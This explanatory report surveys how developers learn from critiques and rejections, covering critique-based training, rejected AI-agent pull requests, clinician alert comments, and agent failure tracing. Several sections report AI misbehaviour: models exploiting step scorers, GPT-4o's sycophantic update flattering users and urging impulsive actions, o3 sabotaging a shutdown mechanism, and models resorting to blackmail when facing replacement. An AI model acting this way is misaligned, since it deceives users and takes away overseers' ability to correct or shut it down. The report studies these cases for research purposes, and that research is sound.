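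They used the critiques in two ways. In *self-distillation*, they trained the model to produce its improved second answer straight away. In *feedback modelling*, they trained it to predict the critique. The table below compares these methods with GRPO on the verdict alone. The first three rows show the share of test problems the model got right, and the last shows a score out of 10.

| | Before training | Verdict only | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
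|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME24) | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Story writing (LitBench) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

The gains were very large on the puzzles and much smaller in mathematics. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 4.2% to 5.8%, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem, equals about half a problem. Song and colleagues suggest that critiques help most when the test closely resembles the training tasks, as it did for the puzzles.

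To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, the researchers replaced each one with a sentence saying only whether the model's previous answer was correct. The model still got a second try, but self-distillation worked much less well. This is the most direct evidence that an explanation adds something to a verdict. The benefit also depends on how developers use the explanation. When the researchers just put the critiques into the conversation and rewarded good answers as usual, first answers usually improved no more than with verdicts alone, although one puzzle was a striking exception.

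However, the critic had about 30 times as many parameters as the model it was teaching, so some of the gain may have come from its greater knowledge of how to solve the problems. A reviewer who types "looks wrong, check the year" gives much less help. A developer training a frontier model may also have no stronger model to write critiques.

*Critique-GRPO* (2025) found that combining critiques with numerical rewards beat numerical rewards alone across eight reasoning tasks. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) compared a critic that gives a score with one that writes a comment, both trained on 1,280 customer-service tasks. On 100 new attempts in the same setting, the scores explained 41% of the variation in results and the comments explained 33%, yet an agent trained with the comments performed better. A score can predict failure more accurately than a comment and still be less useful for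 avoiding it, because it doesn't show what to change.

All these critiques came from models, but *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used critiques written by people to train a reward model that explains its verdicts. The model earned extra reward when its main arguments matched the human critic's, but only if its verdict was also right. The paper reports promising results compared with rewarding the verdict alone. Requiring a correct verdict guards against rewarding a persuasive explanation for a wrong one, but it doesn't help if the human critics borrowed their arguments from an AI, as most of the causal-inference specialists did.

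Developers can also label each step of an answer, which addresses credit assignment more directly. They usually train a second model to score the steps, and the model learning from those scores can learn to exploit the scorer. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a small model's score on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31% after training on step scores. In another, rephrasing the model's answers removed 43% of the gain in reward, so much of what it had learned was a style of writing. Researchers avoided the problem in one case by using step scores only for questions on which every attempt had failed. GRPO would otherwise learn nothing from those questions, because all the answers get the same verdict.

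## What developers can repair from unexplained rejections

A model can learn in training from rejections that nobody understands, provided there are enough of them. But a developer who wants to repair a fault by hand has to find it first, and an unexplained rejection doesn't even establish that there was a fault.

### Rejected code changes

The best public record of rejections comes from open-source software. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, people propose changes to a project by submitting *pull requests*, which the project's maintainers can merge or close. AI agents now write many of these requests, and anyone can read the discussion under each one.

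Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, collected 654 requests that projects had closed without merging, 109 from each of five coding agents and 109 from people. Two researchers read each discussion and looked for the main reason for the rejection. In 67.9% of cases there was no clear reason. The figure was 69.0% for the agents' requests and 62.4% for the people's, a gap that could be due to chance. Silence is therefore not mainly a reaction to AI. (Some of the "human" requests may also contain AI-written code that nobody labelled.)

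The agents differed more from each other, with a figure of 82.6% for both Cursor and OpenAI's Codex but 49.5% for both Claude Code and Devin. Devin's figure is low partly because Devin automatically closes its own inactive requests and posts a comment saying so, which the researchers counted as a reason.

Four other studies found a smaller share of rejections left unexplained. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 92 rejected pull requests from Claude Code. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) covers only bug fixes, and *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) covers only security-related changes. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixed sample of 600. The last column of the table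 adds up each study's categories for bugs, poor design, incomplete work and failed tests.

| | Rejected requests | No reason found | Closed for inactivity | Fault in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakashima and colleagues, agents only | 545 | 69.0% | 7.5% | 2% |
| Watanabe and colleagues | 92 | 64.1% | 2.2% | 4% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 | 49.3% | 17.3% | 13% |
| Rabbi and colleagues | 219 | 38.8% | 12.3% | 21% |
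| Ehsani and colleagues | 600 | 38% (nobody reviewed the request) | part of the 38% | 22% |

The 38% in the last row measures something different, because Ehsani and colleagues counted requests that closed without any meaningful human involvement. Their count includes requests that a bot closed for inactivity, which the other studies treat as a reason, and leaves out any that a maintainer discussed and then closed without explanation. The study has no category for unknown reasons. Apart from 38 requests that were no longer online, the researchers assigned a reason to all the others, including 99 that failed automated checks. A failed check is independent evidence of a problem, but the maintainer may have closed the request for another reason.

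Several things could explain the other gaps. Maintainers may say more when security is at stake, and the bug-fix study left out Codex, one of the agents with the most silent rejections. Classifying the requests also takes judgement, and the two people who sorted Watanabe and colleagues' sample, working independently, chose the same category only 68.5% of the time. Four of the five samples come from a single collection, AIDev, so some requests may appear in more than one study.

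### Rejections that aren't about the code

Many of the stated reasons have nothing to do with quality. For example, a maintainer can reject good code because a colleague finished first. Of the 169 agent requests that Nakashima and colleagues did not class as silent, only 12 failed because of a bug, poor design or needless complexity. Fifty were rejected in favor of another solution, 41 had gone inactive, and 16 were experiments that nobody meant to merge. In the sample of 600, 142 requests duplicated another one.

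The share of the 545 rejected agent requests that had faulty code could be anywhere from 2% to 73%. It is 2% if none of the requests rejected without comment had faulty code, and 73% if all of them did, along with eight that drew only ambiguous comments. The explained rejections don't show where in that range the true share falls, because the reason for a rejection may affect whether anyone writes it down. For example, a maintainer might explain a disagreement about design at length but close hopeless code without comment.

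A developer who counts every rejection as a fault could therefore spend weeks looking for bugs in working code. Counting every acceptance as a success would be a mistake too. When Rabbi and colleagues ran a security scanner on 675 security-related requests, it flagged possible new weaknesses in 104, and maintainers had merged many of those.

Nakashima and colleagues propose simple rules for filtering out silent rejections, such as removing any request that its own author closed within a week. On average, that rule correctly sorts 69% of each kind of rejection, silent and explained. Filtering gives researchers a cleaner sample but doesn't recover the missing reasons. Rabbi and colleagues would rather have reviewers add a one-word tag such as "risk", "test" or "design". Since so many rejections aren't about quality, "duplicate" and "no longer needed" would probably be even more useful.

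### Irritated clinicians and broken alerts

Even a rude remark can help a developer find a fault. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues studied alerts at Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital network. Its software warns staff when a patient's record meets the conditions of a rule, such as low potassium in someone taking the heart drug digoxin. Staff who override an alert can type a comment. Hospitals typically keep these comments for audits, and the people who maintain the rules don't see them. At Partners, a student researcher happened to read some and noticed how angry they were.

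The researchers examined the 120 rules that had received at least ten comments between May 2015 and March 2017. For each rule, they read up to 50 comments and compared them with the patients' charts and the rule's logic. They classed 62 rules as broken, meaning that the alert had appeared at least once when it shouldn't have under the rule's stated logic. Another 13 worked as written but didn't account for something important in the chart. These 75 rules made up 27% of all the rules in use.

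One clinician rejected the potassium alert with the comment "Inappropriate warning as K [potassium] is 4.3". The alert turned out to appear whenever the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (a damaged blood sample) instead of a number. After a repair, these alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week.

Another rule recommended a beta blocker for patients with heart disease. Staff replied "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" and "you are stupid". Carvedilol is a beta blocker, but the software filed it under "alpha/beta blockers", a class the rule didn't include. A third rule called for blood tests for patients on cyclosporine, even if they used it only as eye drops. The maintainers corrected that rule too, though the number of alerts didn't fall noticeably.

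The clinicians, like the child-welfare staff who doubted faulty risk scores, knew facts that contradicted the software. The researchers could see the rules' logic, and they worked out the cause from comments that averaged only 25 characters.

When Aaron and colleagues ranked the alert rules by how often their alerts drew a comment, only 8 of the top 20 had a malfunction, whereas a random order would give about 12. When they ranked the rules by the share of comments with irritated words or punctuation, 16 of the top 20 had a malfunction. A classifier they trained on labelled comments found 17, but took much more work to set up.

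The researchers counted comments rather than every override, so this isn't quite a test of counting bare rejections. Override counts can also mislead. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert whose override rate depends on the number of patients and how ill they are, so a rise in overrides might mean only that the hospital is busy.

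The success at Partners may also be hard to repeat with modern AI, because a neural network has no written rule that someone can correct by adding a missing drug class. The definition of "broken" was broad too, since one bad alert among 50 comments was enough to meet it.

Staff also have to write something meaningful. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Staff selected no reason for 37.7% of them. For another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which explains little. They typed a comment for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those comments were nonsense such as "CCCC". People may put more effort into comments if they know someone reads them. Partners now sends its maintainers a daily email with every new comment and highlights the irritated ones.

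### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI went ahead with an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, despite receiving a vague warning in time to act on it. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. According to OpenAI, its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

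Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not identified the problem as sycophancy, the habit of pleasing users at the expense of honesty, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. None of the evaluations the company used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company weighed good test results against what it calls "subjective flags", and released the model.

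The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. The updated model flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions on 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Restoring an old version requires no diagnosis, but it also removes any improvements in the new one.

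OpenAI looked for a cause afterwards. Its first explanation, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces on the company's community forum, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, it explained in more detail that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and didn't report retraining the model with each change removed in turn, which would be the obvious test.

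The trial with users was weaker evidence than it seemed, because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the update had trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks. A model that flatters people should do well on such a test. The testers' unease was more independent evidence, even though nobody could quantify it.

If a bad release does 20 times as much harm as a delay, the expected-loss rule favours a delay whenever the chance of a serious problem is above about 5%. The hard part is estimating that chance when testers say a model seems "slightly off". A company could do so only by recording its testers' suspicions and what happened after each release. This case became public because the testers were right, and OpenAI's account doesn't cover how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine.

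OpenAI has since promised to block releases based on such warnings, even when the metrics look good, and to test for sycophancy. It could also have tried to find out what caused the testers' unease, as researchers did with the neonatal nurses. If the testers had picked out the conversations that bothered them, the company might have spotted the flattery and measured how common it was before the release.

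### One behaviour with two possible causes

People may agree on what a system did wrong but disagree about how to repair it. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 model often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on, sometimes even when it had been told to allow the shutdown.

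If the model was trying to preserve itself, developers would probably have to change its training. If the instructions left it unclear whether finishing the task mattered more than allowing the shutdown, clearer wording might be enough.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* tested these explanations in 2025. The researchers read the reasoning that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote as it worked, and concluded that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they changed the instructions to state explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, all stopped resisting. When they instead told the models to allow a shutdown only after the task was complete, the models complied perfectly.

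Gemini's reasoning also suggested that it often took the whole situation for a puzzle. In the comments on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, one of the researchers compares this to an escape room in which a player reaches for a key and a voice announces that taking it will end the game early. Many players would assume the voice was part of the game.

Clearer instructions have not always worked so well. Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that they reduced resistance in OpenAI's models but often didn't eliminate it. The group's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models and confirms that the strength and clarity of the instruction matter. Models were less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt than in the user's message, even though developers normally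 put standing instructions in the system prompt. A repair that worked in one place might therefore stop working if a developer moved it to the other.

Critics in the same comments object that an instruction can suppress a behaviour without removing its cause. A model that recognises it can't finish a task if it is switched off may apply the same reasoning in situations no instruction covers. One commenter cites Anthropic experiments in which most models resorted to blackmail when facing replacement, even without an explicit goal. The researchers reply that they changed the instructions to find out what caused the behaviour in this environment, and that they aren't proposing clearer wording as a general fix. They also accept that their results don't rule out some drive towards self-preservation.

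The critics are right that the repair is limited, though the researchers correctly describe what their experiment tested. Rewriting the instructions takes little effort, so a developer might as well do it first. The developer should then test the model on new tasks where resisting shutdown would help and no instruction mentions it. If the model still resists shutdown, the new wording fixed only one instance of the problem.

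### Tracing the step that failed

Google DeepMind's researchers suspected two causes and could test each by changing a sentence. A developer looking at a long agent run may have hundreds of steps to check and no suspected cause. In automated failure tracing, a tracer, usually a language model, reads the log of a failed run and tries to identify the step that caused the failure. It doesn't need a reason for the rejection, so in principle it could make unexplained rejections much more useful.

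The 2025 benchmark Who&When set the standard for this task. It has 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents, each labeled with the agent responsible and the decisive error, the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. *AgenTracer* reports that leading reasoning models were generally less than 10% accurate at tracing failures. A small model trained for the job did better than much larger general ones.

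*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) went further by having a model map how each step used the results of earlier ones. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, a second agent compared two rankings but overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in the retrieved table. As a result, step 19 reported that the rankings had five films in common, when they had six. Linking the three steps let DeFA compare the table with the second agent's reading of it, and it correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

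*Who&When Pro*, a successor to the original benchmark, contains 12,326 failures with more reliable labels. Researchers made each one by replaying a successful run up to a certain point and inserting a single error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept the run only if the error made it fail, so they had experimental evidence of the cause. The table compares DeFA with a simple judge that reads the whole log at once. Both use the language model GLM-5.2, and the Pro figures come from a subset of 300 text-only runs.

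| | Who&When, simple judge | Who&When, DeFA | Pro, simple judge | Pro, DeFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right agent | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.4% | 85.4% |
| Exact step | 17.9% | 52.7% | 69.7% | 80.3% |
| Within three steps | 68.5% | 71.7% | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| Right kind of error | – | – | 28.0% | 41.0% |

On the older benchmark, DeFA is much better at finding the exact step but only slightly better at getting within three steps, so a developer willing to read a few steps on either side would gain little from it. The last row is more discouraging, because even the better method identified the kind of error less than half the time. A developer who has the right step but the wrong explanation may still make the wrong repair.

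The higher scores on Pro may also overstate performance in real work. An error that someone inserts into a successful run probably stands out more than one in a run with several weak steps. People can also reasonably disagree about the cause of a natural failure. If one agent misreads a number and another fails to check it, correcting either step might have prevented the failure.

The best evidence that tracing is useful comes from an experiment in which Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's findings to Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into reusable instructions for agents. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill's usual procedure.

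High accuracy can also reflect a quirk of the benchmark. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that on one set of retail tasks, always naming the last step is right 96% of the time. In many of these runs, the agent failed by leaving something out, and the label often falls at the end of the run. An omission has no natural location in a log, so a tracer's ability to match the label matters little.

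Some coding runs fail because the task is defective. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, a system that decides whether the agent or the task caused a failure. Its best version, which could run code and tests, agreed with people at 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. People agreed with each other at 0.93. Weaker models too often attributed the agent's mistakes to the task.

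In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) raise the more basic objection that reading a finished log can't separate the cause of a failure from something that merely accompanies it. For instance, one earlier study listed poor verification as a type of failure but found that it was also common in successful runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to restore the agent to an earlier point in the run, change only the suspected part of its history and let it continue. If the outcome changes, and does so consistently over repeated attempts when chance is involved, the suspected part was a cause.

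Their own data show how a simple count can mislead. In a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, 84.9% of the successful attacks came through responses from outside services, but 84.6% of the tasks they could classify delivered the attack that way. The high count therefore mostly reflected how the designers built the benchmark, rather than a serious weak point. Likewise, a developer who finds that 85% of rejected emissions figures come from scanned reports should first find out what share of all the figures come from scanned reports.

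Restoring an earlier state can fail to reproduce the original run if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved an agent's environment at 24 points and restored five copies of each. The copies always agreed with each other. But when tools failed at random 5% of the time, the copies differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points, and at a 20% failure rate they differed at 20. The saved state had left out the position in the random number sequence that determined when a tool failed. Saving that position too removed every difference.

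Tracers that look for a decisive error also assume that the run failed. The benchmarks guarantee that it did, but a log of rejections can include sound runs. Given a sound code change that a maintainer closed as a duplicate, DeFA would still look for a decisive error. Suppose that 30 of 100 rejected runs contain a real error, and that a tracer names a step in every run but finds the right one in only half of those 30. The developer gets 15 useful leads and 85 misleading ones. If a one-word tag such as "duplicate" removed 60 of the 70 sound runs first, the developer would get the same 15 useful leads and only 25 misleading ones.
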